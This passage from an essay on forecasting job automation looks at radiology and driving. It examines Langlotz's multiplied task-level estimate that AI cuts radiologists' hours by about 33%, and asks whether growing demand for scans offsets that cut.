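This list of five roles was a better guide than Hinton's advice, and it did not rely on hindsight, because the Vancouver study, the failure of the mammography software and the effects of digital images were all public before 2016. But the list had no dates, and Gans and his co-authors left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill the roles, so it could have been right about every role even if radiologists had lost their jobs.

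Simply dating each part would have helped less. If we take Hinton's dates for sensing, 2021 to 2026, and add a five-year lag, we get widespread use between 2026 and 2031. A student who read that in 2016 would still have had good reason to avoid radiology. A forecaster needed to know how radiologists spend their day and who pays them, and to estimate future demand for scans, which is not one of the four parts.

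Langlotz has since made a more complete split forecast. He estimated how 15 uses of AI would affect each of a radiologist's tasks within five years, and multiplied the effects. For plain X-rays, his figures include a 40% cut from letting AI handle normal images alone and a 20% cut from drafting reports. With the smaller effects, the remaining reading time is

0.98 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1.02 × 0.80 ≈ 0.45

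or a saving of about 55%. The 1.02 stands for extra work, because AI will also find things that radiologists would not have looked for. Over the whole job, Langlotz expects AI to cut working hours by 33%, with a range from 14% to 49%.

Multiplying the effects assumes they are independent, and they probably aren't. If AI removes the normal images, the remaining ones are harder, and a drafted report may save less time on them. Langlotz also had to use his own judgment for many inputs, and he regards the total as the upper end of what is likely because not every hospital will adopt every tool.

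Langlotz concludes that radiologists are unlikely to lose their jobs, because growth in imaging should more than offset the work AI saves. His central figures don't quite support this. Work would have to grow by 49% in five years to offset a 33% cut. His evidence for growth is that CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in a decade, which is about 41% in five years. At that rate, the need for radiologists would fall by about 5%. The existing shortage could absorb a fall of that size, and with slower adoption the need would grow, so he may well be right about jobs. But he modeled 15 uses of AI and not the demand for scans, which affects the employment forecast at least as much.

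### What two famous cases can show

People discuss driving and radiology because confident forecasts about them failed. Examples chosen for that reason will make splitting the forecast look good, since nearly any method that adds a delay would have done better than Ford's date or Hinton's advice. Interpreters and translators would be a less favorable example, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics considered demand for their work and still missed the fall in their numbers.

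Adoption is also slower in both jobs because a single mistake can kill someone and regulators decide who may do the work. Mousa contrasts this with content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Moderators don't need a licence, and a wrong decision rarely leads to a lawsuit. A forecaster who used radiology's adoption lag to predict when moderation would be automated would have been badly wrong.

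Gans goes further, comparing radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and arguing that since the job most obviously at risk has survived, people in other jobs can be more confident. This doesn't follow, because radiologists faced only some of the threats that other workers face. Automation threatened mainly the sensing part of their job, and payment and liability rules protected them in a way that they don't protect programmers or customer service staff.

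The two histories show that a machine can beat experts on a test for years while the experts grow in number and earn more, and that the part of a job that looks easiest, such as highway driving, can take longer to automate than the part that looks hardest. They can't show how much splitting a job into parts improves a forecast's accuracy on average, because nobody in 2004, 2010 or 2016 wrote down a date for every part of either job alongside a date for the whole. Langlotz's forecast comes closest, and researchers can score it at the end of 2030.
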